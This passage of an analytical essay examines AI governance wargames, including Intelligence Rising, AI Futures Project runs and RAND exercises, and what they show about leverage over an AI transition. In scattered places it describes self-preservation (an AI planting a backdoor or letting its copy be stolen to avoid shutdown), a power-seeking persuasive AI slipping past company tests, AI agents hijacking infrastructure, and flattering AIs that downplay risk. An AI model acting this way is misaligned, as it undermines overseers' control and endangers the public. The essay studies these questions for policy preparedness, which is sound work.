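Most of the games had 8 to 12 players, in teams of two or three. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, recounting the main events and ranking how strongly 11 themes, such as espionage and military threats, had featured. Facilitators completed 17 forms. For the study, the three facilitators reread their own forms and separately listed the patterns they had seen. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, then led them in sorting their answers into clusters.

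The facilitators wrote separate lists, which stopped one person's view from dominating at the start. But they had been sharing lessons for years, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. For 26 of the games they had no form to check their memories against, although they had written client reports after about a quarter of all the games. The oldest game had taken place nearly four years earlier.

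Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report their findings in phrases such as "most games" and "quite a few games". They don't give the number of games that ended well with an agreement or the number that ended well without one. Readers can learn which decisions players kept facing and what they usually chose, but they can't use the study to estimate anyone's leverage.

### Companies moved faster than governments

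In most games, the companies advanced faster than the governments could plan for. Some government players were still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons when companies were already trying to automate jobs on a large scale or build AGI.

The designers built much of the governments' lag into the game. Unless governments act early, the rules let companies race ahead and create problems that states then have to deal with, so the lag is not a finding about the real world. But the rules also give governments a way to keep up, which players seldom used. They often struggled to think of inventive regulations and mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. When governments did take strong action on AI safety early in a game, they sometimes moved on to other goals a few turns later.

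The limit on actions may explain some of this. Companies' researchers make progress every turn without using a policy action, but a government must use one of its two to introduce a new regulation. An American team that sanctions China and responds to a scandal over fake videos has no actions left for the next generation of AI.

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which drew on newer research into how to govern advanced AI. They left games with this feature out of the study, which makes the 43 games easier to compare but excludes the version in which government players probably had the most help. If governments kept up much better with the policy tree, the lag in the older games would be better evidence of what players can think of in half an hour than of how slow regulation has to be.

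### Who made the decision to deploy

The teams usually formed blocs along national lines. Players representing the Chinese government and Tencent or Baidu spent most of their turns around the same table, choosing actions together, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and not told them to cooperate. American government players spent the early turns trying to win over the American companies, which acted without their government's knowledge much more often than the Chinese companies did.

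Late in a game, the United States often formed a partnership with a company instead of taking it over. The company then often kept the final decision on whether to deploy the most advanced AI, while the government kept the military power to protect the company. The American president could therefore still need to persuade the chief executive to delay deployment, despite having an army, a budget and a formal partnership.

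The rules contributed to this difference too. Facilitators accepted full nationalisation in China but required extra dice rolls for an American attempt, to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. An American team that settled for a partnership may have done so just to avoid a roll it expected to fail.

American teams also very rarely used the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private firms for national defence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think companies escaped this because they had gained so much soft power and money by the later turns. If so, the American government loses leverage over a successful company with every turn it waits. A real government might gain leverage by waiting, since a company that frightens the public could be easier to nationalise than a little-known one.

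Gruetzemacher told Axios in 2025 that who holds power in the United States tends to be one of the biggest variables in the games. No player controls this, because the facilitator rolls dice to choose the president in place of voters. If changes of president matter as much in reality, American voters have a lot of leverage over an AI race.

Countries that were losing the race could also affect the outcome, mostly how bad it was. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the most advanced AI. Military conflict never improved an ending. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the survivors a strong reason to deploy AI in a hurry. Blockading Taiwan's chip exports slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the world less stable.

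### Agreements and secret defections

Good endings almost always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete. This requirement was partly an effect of the safety roll. Players found coordination hard, and when they left negotiations until the end, they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states. They had the best chance of success when they recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification.

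Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or jointly develop the most advanced AI, and teams often defected from these agreements. In some games, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply or try to cheat. The more work the players had put into verification, the harder cheating was. Usually at least one team with significant research capacity defected.

Players may be more trustworthy than this suggests. If each of the four parties to a treaty has a 16% chance of cheating, at least one will cheat in about half of all games. So most teams could keep most of their promises even if most treaties had a cheat. That makes verification more valuable, because it has to catch only one or two parties.

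Asking the question in secret probably also encouraged cheating. It gave the idea to players who had not thought of breaking the treaty, and they could do it with a single word. A real president would need scientists, officials and a hidden data centre to do the same, and anyone involved might leak the plan.

### Why nobody delayed at the end

No team in the study delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, though facilitators explicitly offered deploying teams that option in almost all the games. Many players knew about AI safety before the games, and those representing companies had often spent much of the game telling governments how important it was.

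We can calculate how rare delays would have to be for a result like this to be unsurprising. If each of $n$ independent games has the same probability $p$ of a delay, the chance of seeing no delays at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 43 games, the bound is 6.7%, so 43 games without a delay would be quite surprising if players delayed in more than about one game in 15.

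However, fewer than 43 games may have reached the choice. "Almost all" allows for exceptions, and a few games ended early because one side gained a decisive advantage without the most advanced AI. The facilitators may also misremember some games. The bound rises as the number of usable games falls, and the last row gives the bound if we count only as many games as have written forms.

| Games in which a team faced the choice | Upper bound on the chance of a delay |
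|---|---|
| 43 | 6.7% |
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 17 | 16.2% |

The games were not independent either, because the same three people ran them all and each presumably had a habitual way of offering the choice. As a rough illustration, suppose each facilitator ran about 14 games, and games with the same facilitator had a correlation of 0.1. The 43 games would then give about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the bound would be about 15%.

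Even after these corrections, the result is only the chance that similar players would delay in this game. A real chief executive would have weeks to decide, lawyers and a board to consult, and employees who might resign. Most importantly, the executive would have to live with the consequences of a disaster, unlike a player who fails the safety roll.

The game also gives teams strong reasons to deploy. Several teams often reach the most advanced AI on the final turn, and a team that waits may never get another turn to deploy.

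Even a team that takes the danger seriously may prefer to deploy. If its system has an 80% chance of being safe and a rival will deploy regardless, the team faces the risk from the rival's system either way, so that risk doesn't affect its choice. Deploying adds an extra 20% chance of disaster but gives the team a share of the victory, which would otherwise go to the rival alone. Staying out is better only if the team considers the rival's victory at least 80% as good as a shared one.

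A team should stay out only if the rival's victory is worth at least a certain fraction of a shared victory, and that fraction always equals the team's own chance of being safe. If more safety work raises that chance to 95%, the rival's victory must be at least 95% as good as a shared one. Safety work therefore makes waiting harder to justify because it makes deployment less dangerous.

A treaty that protects each state's autonomy can make a rival's victory less frightening. An American team that expects to keep its elections and courts after a Chinese victory has much less to lose by waiting.

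### Early pauses and late delays

The deploying teams may have had leverage, because they could have delayed. None did, so the games are evidence of how unwilling players were to delay at the last moment, but not of how much a delay would have achieved. During a delay, a rival might have deployed instead, stolen the waiting system, or used the time to agree on safety tests.

A reader of AI 2027 suggested that an AI expecting a shutdown could plant a backdoor in the company's network or let a competitor steal a copy of the AI. Neither had happened in the AI Futures Project's wargames at that point, possibly because the players lacked imagination.

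Players sometimes paused before anyone had reached AGI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this frequently led to better endings. Pausing gave teams time to verify safety before the technology had advanced too far, though they call such caution "perhaps less realistic".

Pausing is easier early in the game, when nobody has to give up a victory that is one dice roll away. A team that pauses then has several turns to see whether its rivals pause too, and can start again if they don't. Governments have also had less time to fall behind the companies. By the last turn, the decision may belong to a single chief executive who expects somebody else to deploy within minutes.

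The best way to improve the outcome depends on both how much leverage people have and how likely they are to use it. Suppose an early pause improves the chance of a good ending by 20 percentage points, and players choose one in a fifth of games. Suppose a last-minute delay improves it by 40 points, but players choose one in only 6.7% of games, the highest rate consistent with seeing none in 43 games. Early pauses would then add an average of 4 points per game and late delays less than 3, so it would make more sense to work on making early pauses more common.

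These figures are invented, and the real evidence for early pauses is fairly limited. Few games included an agreement to slow down, and the facilitators say their optimism about coordination comes from "a handful of games". The groups that paused may also have been unusually cooperative. The rules also reward early safety work, and a pause gives teams time to do it.

The difference between an early pause and a late delay isn't always clear. In the online game in which China attacked Alphabet, the Chinese team spent years checking its system before deploying it. One facilitator might call that a delay over safety concerns, and another ordinary testing. Reclassifying one game would change a result of zero.

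Organisers could find out what a late delay achieves by imposing one. In some games, the facilitator would tell the deploying team that its board had voted to wait two years, then run one more turn. Organisers would learn how the other players respond when a company waits, but not how often companies would choose to wait.

### A cautious United States and a cautious China

The AI Futures Project's exercise starts much closer to the end of the race. Thomas Kwa played in two runs that differed mainly in which government took the danger seriously.

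In one game, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In another, which the organisers called "Optimal China", the Chinese government had those traits instead. It would accept neither a catastrophe caused by AI nor American dominance of AI. The other players played AI companies, Europe and the safety community roughly as they expected the real ones to behave, and the AIs won easily.

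Kwa concluded that China has much less leverage than the United States over a treaty to pause AI, citing America's advantage in computing power and its influence over other countries. When China made a counterproposal, even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

He also compared what each side could expect without a deal. The United States would probably win the race, with some risk that an AI would take over. China would probably lose it, so it had reason to accept almost any American proposal that gave it a share of the future. When China proposed a pause, it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't care about the risk.

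To make the argument easier to check, this example uses invented scores for each country's future: 0 if an AI takes over, 10 if the other country dominates, and 100 if the country leads the world alone. A treaty removes the risk of a takeover and divides 100 points between the two countries. Without a treaty, the United States leads the world alone unless an AI takes over.

An American president who thinks the risk of a takeover is 60% values racing at 40 points, and so prefers to split the points evenly. China signs the treaty because it expects at most 10 points without one. A president who thinks the risk is 10% values racing at 90 points. To persuade that president, China would have to accept less than 10 points, which is no better for it than the American dominance it was determined to avoid.

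In this example, the treaty depends on how dangerous the American president thinks racing is, and China's caution makes little difference. But between those extremes, China has more room to bargain. A president who thinks the risk is 30% would accept anything above 70 points, which leaves China with almost 30. China could also try to change the president's estimate of the risk, for example by sharing its safety research.

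Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, accepted that China was in a difficult position but thought it could have played more boldly. He wanted to run the game again with China pushing harder for a deal early. He may be right, and if so, the game understated China's leverage.

China also had little time. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, an AI that is better than the best people at everything, arrived. Nine months is enough to make an offer or a threat, but not to build new chip factories or win over America's allies. In a game that started five years earlier, China might have had much more leverage, but the United States would also have had longer to respond.

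### What two games can tell us about casting

These runs compare two casts, with one game each. If the cast made no difference and humans won half of all games, one pair in four would still come out this way by chance. If humans really won 70% of games with a cautious United States and 30% with a cautious China, organisers would need about 25 games with each cast to have a good chance of detecting even a difference that large. A proper comparison would take a lot of work, but it is possible, since the AI Futures Project has run its exercise more than 30 times.

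Both governments were also cast differently in the two games. One had a cautious United States and an ordinary China, and the other had the reverse. To measure the effect of American caution alone, organisers would have to compare the first game with one in which neither government was cautious. They would also need games in which both were cautious, because Chinese caution may matter a great deal once the Americans also want a treaty.

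The AI's values also differed, because chance determined them, as in the game that Adler played. In "Optimal China" the AI sought power, within some ethical limits. The American companies missed this because they tested mainly for extreme misbehaviour that it would have avoided anyway. The AI was also very persuasive, and Kwa wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games. The humans might have won despite the failed treaty if the AI had been friendlier or less persuasive.

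The American government's brief determined much of the outcome in the other game. It described a government like the one in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo said the scenario assumes the government does what the project recommends.

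A game with such a government starts with the hardest political problem already solved, so it can't show whether an American president would propose a pause. It can still provide some evidence about whether China and the companies would go along, provided that their players were free to refuse or cheat.

*AI 2040* also treats the United States as the country with the main choice. American presidential candidates debate its five policies, which range from racing at full speed to shutting down AI development. One involves sabotaging or otherwise slowing China, and two involve a deal with it. This focus may well be realistic, given how much of the world's computing power American companies control. But players who think this way may put more effort into finding good American moves than good Chinese ones.

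Kokotajlo told Lawfare he possibly regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks it more realistic that serious domestic regulation would come first and make the deal more likely. If so, Congress has some leverage over the deal, but in a game with a single American player, the president would get the credit for that leverage.

"Optimal China" also included a power struggle inside an American AI company. One of the AI's goals was to follow its published rules, which told it to respect principles such as human rights and then to obey its system prompt, the standing instructions written by its operators. The struggle therefore depended partly on who physically controlled the computers and could change those instructions. An engineer with the right password could briefly have more leverage than a chief executive, even one with the authority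 to stop a deployment.

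## Exercises for serving officials and company staff

In RAND's two-hour "Day After AGI" exercises, 10 to 16 people usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of cabinet secretaries and other senior officials who advise the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. Nobody plays the president, so each session ends with advice but no presidential decision.

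### Two turns of advice

In each turn, an expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the United States should try to achieve, what it could do and what might follow. The researchers give the players possible responses, presented as the work of the players' fictional staffs. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics, technology and known security weaknesses are otherwise much as they are today.

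The format is much older than the current interest in AGI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a "Day After" exercise about a conflict between Iran and the United States. RAND ran the exercise six times in the first half of 1995, revising it along the way. Analysts had already used the method to study nuclear proliferation.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) start their AI exercise with a disaster because they think AGI's effects are so uncertain that American policy will probably develop more through crises than through laws passed in advance. They may well be right about how governments behave, but when an exercise starts at that point, companies and regulators have already made the decisions that might have prevented the disaster.

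RAND asks players for "light roleplay". Someone playing the Treasury secretary represents that department's interests and responsibilities but isn't bound by them, and doesn't have to guess how any real secretary would behave. This also removes some of the pressure that makes real officials disagree. A player who recommends disconnecting the banks won't have to deal with the banks afterwards, as a real Treasury secretary would. The groups may therefore accept drastic measures more easily than a real committee would.

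The committee's leverage over a disaster depends partly on how the president responds to its advice. Suppose that a recommendation to shut down a network raises the chance that the president orders the shutdown by 50 percentage points, from 20% to 70%, and that the order would cut the chance of disaster by 40 points. The committee's leverage is then 50% of 40, or 20 points. The exercise doesn't provide an estimate of either effect, because nobody plays the president and the designers have already written the second turn.

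### Whom to blame for Los Angeles

RAND ran "Robot Insurgency", its exercise about a cyberattack on Los Angeles, four times over two months from spring 2025. In the scenario, attackers have hijacked driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power, and similar attacks are happening around the world. Smith and colleagues found that the players' advice in the first turn depended mostly on whom they suspected.

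If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI that nobody controlled was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before it spread. These responses conflict, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

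The researchers did not specify the culprit, so players were bound to spend time on that question. The more informative result is that different culprits call for conflicting responses, so a wrong guess could do harm. Players also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

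An invented example shows how much it could help to know who was responsible. Suppose the advisers think there is a 50% chance that China was responsible, a 30% chance that an uncontrolled AI was, and a 20% chance that terrorists were. The right response for the actual culprit works 60% of the time, and any other response fails. If the advisers have to guess, they do best to blame China, and they succeed 30% of the time, compared with 60% if they know the culprit.

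But that assumes there is a good response to each culprit. Many players thought responding effectively to the AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread as far as it does in the second turn. If the right response to the AI works only 5% of the time, knowing the culprit raises the overall chance of success to 43.5% instead of 60%, and almost all of the remaining gain comes from cases where terrorists were responsible. So unless the government also had some way to fight the AI, better attribution would help much less in the scenario that led players to ask for it.

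In the second turn, the players learned that the AI agents had done it and had begun taking over factories. Every group wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Every group said that cooperation with China would be vital, and players suggested setting up a private channel in advance for this kind of emergency. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications by then, so the channel would need its own secure equipment.

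The groups also disagreed about what to ask of the public. In two of the exercises, some players wanted civilians to destroy machines that the AI might use, as a form of civil defence. Others objected that people might destroy systems needed to end the crisis. RAND recorded this as a need for a public messaging plan, which is accurate but understates the players' disagreement over what the message should be.

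### How many players had done the job

RAND designed the exercise to simulate a Principals Committee meeting, but most of the players had never been principals. The totals here are sums of the figures Smith and colleagues give for each group's composition.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
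| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth run. In the other three runs, 33 of the 39 players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The third group had no principals, and nine of its 12 members were junior analysts. Some of the former officials had been deputy secretaries, who in the real system usually meet in a separate committee one level down.

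The exercise therefore copies the meeting's format more closely than it copies the members. This doesn't ruin the results, since experiments comparing experts with substitutes have found mixed evidence on how much experience changes decisions. It matters more for some findings than for others. When players say that the government has no good way to shut down infected robots, we should trust a serving official from the responsible agency more than a junior analyst, because the official is reporting a fact about the agency. But players don't need senior government experience to notice that a war with China is incompatible with an alliance with China.

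The composition of the groups also happens to provide a rough check on whether the results depend on who played. The demand for better attribution, the wish to shut down vulnerable machines and the call for cooperation with China came up in all four exercises, including one with only officials and one with almost only analysts. We can't say the same about secure communications, which came up in one exercise, or the public's reaction, which came up in two. RAND could make this check much more useful by reporting each group's recommendations separately.

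RAND started its recruitment with people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from other security agencies and policymakers who had expressed interest in AI, so the players were not a random sample of officials. A real committee would include whoever held the posts at the time, and its discussion could be much slower because some members might be hearing about uncontrolled AI agents for the first time.

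### A company that says it has built AGI

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first report that RAND published from the series, covers six runs of a scenario in which no attack has yet occurred. In the version it describes, American intelligence agencies learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

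The players again advise the president, with the facilitator as National Security Advisor. China and the company appear only in the briefings. Players can recommend an offer to either of them, but no one is there to refuse it or ask for more.

Players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. A 12-month deadline might be realistic, or it might be what a party official wanted to hear. The company might have built AGI, or it might have needed money and picked a definition that its newest system met. Players wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself, at home and abroad.

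Participants who wanted to help the company discussed what was holding it back. They often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving AI labs access to sensitive or even classified data. Unlike funding, data access would be hard to undo, because the government couldn't remove what an AI had already learned from the data.

Players disagreed mainly about whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Predd and colleagues found that players who expected one favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or slow down China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

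This gives planners a reason to study, before a crisis, how long a lead in AGI would last. If it would last only a few months, much of the case for bypassing normal procedures disappears. But the exercise doesn't show that beliefs about a lasting advantage caused the recommendations. Someone who already favours confronting China may find it easier to believe that China is about to gain a permanent lead. Organisers could test whether the beliefs affect the recommendations by giving some groups an expert who argues that the advantage would last, and others an equally persuasive expert who argues that it wouldn't. If both sets of groups recommended the same things, the players' beliefs about AGI would matter less than they appeared to.

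### Pressing a national champion

The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France could draw on more official experience, because all 15 to 20 people in each session were senior officials. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The players acted as Cabinet members. Most senior officials advise ministers, so the players probably knew more about what their ministries could do than about how a politician facing an election would decide.

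In the first turn, criminals are using an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The fictional company that makes FlowGPT is a national champion, meaning that the state has publicly backed and funded it. The government can therefore put pressure on the company, for example by threatening to withdraw money or contracts. But according to Shamir and colleagues, acting against the developer also meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting the political and economic damage of moving against a strategic asset.

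In the second turn, a rival releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safety restrictions. Anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, so criminals no longer need FlowGPT and the government has nobody to pressure.

Suppose serious attacks have an 80% chance of continuing without government pressure, and a 30% chance if the government forces the company to restrict FlowGPT. The government's leverage is then 50 percentage points. Once criminals can switch to the rival open model, the same restriction might lower the chance only to 75%, which leaves 5 points of leverage. These numbers are invented, but the designers built the same kind of drop into the scenario by making the rival equally capable. Pressing FlowGPT's developer would still have helped if the rival had been much worse, or too expensive for most criminals to run.

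Even if the open model was certain to arrive, restricting FlowGPT could have prevented attacks until it did. That might have greatly reduced the number of attacks that month but barely changed the total for the year. Officials have little chance in two turns to work out whether a temporary gain is worth a public fight with their own champion.

Players also had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT for themselves, so they depended on the developer's voluntary account of its risks. The developer had an obvious reason to make the risks sound small, and acting on its account could mean doing too little. Suppose officials start out thinking there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. The developer always calls a safe model safe, and also calls a dangerous one safe with probability $b$. If the developer says the model is safe, the chance that it is dangerous is:

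$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{"safe"})=\frac{0.3\,b}{0.3\,b+0.7}$$

If the developer would call a dangerous model safe 90% of the time, its reassurance lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 30% to 28%. If an independent tester would miss the danger 20% of the time, the same reassurance from the tester lowers it to 8%. The developer's account is nearly worthless to officials if they think it would have said much the same thing whether or not the model was dangerous, even if they don't think it is lying.

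Shamir and colleagues report that officials wanted independent experts who could test models, and suggest using public funding and contracts to get more information from developers. This works best before a crisis, while the company still wants the money, because a government that has already paid has less to offer. A government that has spent years praising a national champion will also find it awkward to ask that company for proof.

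The officials also spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis, since cyberattacks happen every day. Thresholds agreed in advance would have saved some of that time. Players found specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk more useful than broad public warnings or silence. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, but the session lasted only two hours, and almost any negotiation would seem slow in that time.

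### Exercises inside AI companies

AI companies have been rehearsing too, but they have published almost nothing about it. Wilkins's article, which described "Pentagon-style" war games at OpenAI and other companies, was based on an Axios story from earlier that day, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). Curi reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe caused by AI. The executives expected a cyberattack, most likely one that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

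Retellings made the story more dramatic. Curi mentioned the Pentagon's war games to make the point that many organisations plan for bad scenarios, not to describe how the companies' exercises work. OpenAI confirmed only that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of scenarios, and said it doesn't treat those scenarios as inevitable. Its description could fit a full wargame with a team playing Congress, or a few managers talking around a table. Anthropic declined to comment.

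Neither article reports the cast, rules, number of sessions or results, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone played an angry voter or whether any company changed its plans afterwards. According to Curi, the planners expect Democrats to gain strength in the midterm elections and to move quickly to shut down AI after a catastrophe. They also expect three obstacles to a shutdown: a Congress that doesn't understand AI, an economy that depends on building data centres, and open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

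All three obstacles may be real, and the last defeated the officials in the FlowGPT exercise. They are also convenient for the companies, because each is a reason to think shutting down AI would fail. Curi reports that the planning focuses mainly on "racing to educate members of Congress", and that executives hope to shape the laws that leaders will turn to after a disaster. If company staff play a Congress that doesn't understand the problem, they will probably conclude that Congress needs their help. Former congressional staff would make better opponents, if they were allowed to surprise the company.

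Five days later, *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) criticised how people react to such exercises. Lawson thinks American cybersecurity policy has repeated the same pattern for thirty years, in which experts imagine a catastrophe and treat it as inevitable, and journalists then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat because serious people are worried about it. RAND ran its exercise in 1995, at the start of that period.

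Lawson is right that rehearsing a disaster doesn't make it more likely. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, and that forecast should be judged on their reasons for it, not on whether their companies hold exercises. Curi does give some evidence besides the exercises, citing a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which an attacker allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. That harm is real, but much less serious than cutting off a country's water.

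### What a list of gaps is worth

Girven says the aim of RAND's series is "not prediction but preparedness". The 52 runs he counted totalled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session.

RAND's notetakers record missing answers, capabilities and plans in every scenario, so exercises on different subjects have produced similar kinds of results. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

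Researchers who ask players what is missing will almost always get a list of gaps, because players facing a disaster can always think of something they would like to have and don't have to pay for it. The existence of such a list is therefore not evidence that a government is badly prepared. The individual items are more useful, because people can check many of them without another game. For example, a lawyer can find out whether any agency may order a factory to disconnect its robots, and an engineer can find out whether the robots have a switch that still works after a hack.

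Warnings about the threat itself are harder to check. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly. But the games are about advanced AI causing profound economic disruption, so players who discussed mass unemployment were partly responding to the scenario they were given. Their agreement is better evidence that existing safety nets would struggle with such a shock than that the shock will happen.

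Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again and give players some of what earlier players lacked. Some might be able to identify the attacker quickly, start with better-protected infrastructure, or receive a finished response plan to criticise. If groups that can identify the attacker stop recommending a mobilisation against China, RAND will have learned something valuable about how better information changes advice. Finding out whether the advice would stop the AI agents would require testing a shutdown on real equipment, or at least letting the players' choices change the second turn.

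## What the format assumes about human choice

A tabletop wargame has to give its players decisions to make, and Perla's definition requires those decisions to affect events. Designers often treat this as the format's main strength. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, attributes wargaming's enduring value partly to a framework that "acknowledges the vital role of human agency". This emphasis on human agency suits a war, in which commanders give orders. An AI transition might have nobody in a comparable position, and a game would then overstate how much people could influence the outcome.

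Written out as an argument, the objection is:

1. A game has to give its players decisions that matter.
2. To do that, designers present the transition as a series of moments at which identifiable people choose, such as a president deciding whether to sign a treaty.
3. In a real transition, people may lose influence through competition, delegation and many small adoptions of AI, without any such moment.
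4. A game about that kind of transition will therefore give its players more leverage than anyone really has.

Few designers would dispute the description of games, although a game can end in a disaster that no player could have prevented. The claim about how people lose influence is much more controversial.

### Losing influence without a decision

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. Once AI can do the work better or more cheaply, that reason disappears. Decision makers everywhere come under pressure to involve fewer people, and those who give in eventually displace those who resist. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as something that no single agent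 brings about through a single defining event.

This can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of an industry's output comes from firms that keep people in charge. The other half comes from firms run mostly by AI, whose output grows by 10% a year relative to the rest. If the human-run firms start with a share $s_0$, their share after $t$ years is:

$$s_t=\frac{s_0}{s_0+(1-s_0)\,1.1^{\,t}}$$

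After 20 years, the share held by the firms that refuse to automate has fallen from 50% to 13%, although none of them ever automated. A single small firm can do almost nothing about this decline. But if one player represented the whole industry, that player could stop it in one turn by deciding that no firm would automate. Combining many small actors into one player therefore allows a decision that nobody in the real industry could make.

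Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that everyone would lose power this way. People may stop earning wages, he argues, but some will still own the companies, and governments can tax whatever the AIs earn. People with money will also keep their influence over culture, because they decide what to pay for. Above all, he finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were aligned, meaning that they did what they were supposed to do. Only a few dozen people would need to cooperate, and truthful AI advisers could warn them. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which aligned AI still leaves everybody powerless are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

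If he is right, the usual cast of presidents and chief executives suits a study of who keeps power. But such a game could hide what happens to everyone else. Four teams might negotiate a peaceful ending that leaves voters and workers with no influence, and no player would represent those groups to object.

In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit objects to a pattern in how people answer the argument. They tell him that the state will redistribute wealth if people lose their jobs. If he says that the state may stop listening to people it no longer needs, they say that culture and democratic institutions will prevent that. If he says that culture may drift too, they propose an economic or political fix. Each reply is reasonable alone, but all three systems weaken for the same reason. Suppose each has a 70% chance of staying under human influence, and any one of them could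 rescue the others. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one stays under human influence is 97%, but if either all of them do or none do, the chance is only 70%.

He also questions whose instructions an aligned AI would follow. A powerful company or government will probably have built the most capable systems, and weaker AIs will already have changed how that institution works. Intelligence Rising avoids this question by giving each AI to a team. When the president's player uses an AI, nobody asks whether it serves the president, the agency that runs it or the company that sold it. The question can come up when the AI has its own player, as it did in the "Optimal China" game, where the outcome of a power struggle inside a company depended partly on who wrote the AI's instructions.

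Davidson tried to strengthen the argument and found it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of firms adapting their products. Customers come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Truthful AIs are still on sale, but most people don't want them. A game designer would struggle to find a decision in this story for a president to make on a particular day, and the customers' choices are too small and numerous for a game to show one by one. The AI Futures Project ran into this limit in one game, when its organisers tried to represent the AIs that the general public was using but couldn't list millions of separate goals.

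In *Why do we need social singularity*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) thinks that gradual scenarios underestimate people. He complains that these scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In his view, the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause the kind of upheaval he calls a "social singularity", much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank when customers rush to withdraw their money.

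Jedlička offers historical analogies but doesn't estimate how likely effective resistance is. Still, people have often fought over new technologies, and it would be surprising if they accepted AI quietly. But he expects resistance to come from coalitions and movements, which AI games usually leave out or combine into one seat. If he is right, people can influence the transition, but the games assign that influence to the wrong actors.

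### Turns slow enough for people to think

In the game Adler played, half an hour at the table stood for a few months. The players then stopped, took in what had happened and decided what to do next. The format assumes that nothing irreversible happens too quickly for people to discuss it.

The assumption becomes much less safe if AI systems do the work between turns. Davidson expects superintelligent AIs to think more than 100 times as fast as people. At 100 times human speed, each copy of the AI would do 25 years of thinking in a three-month round, and 200 years in a two-year turn of Intelligence Rising.

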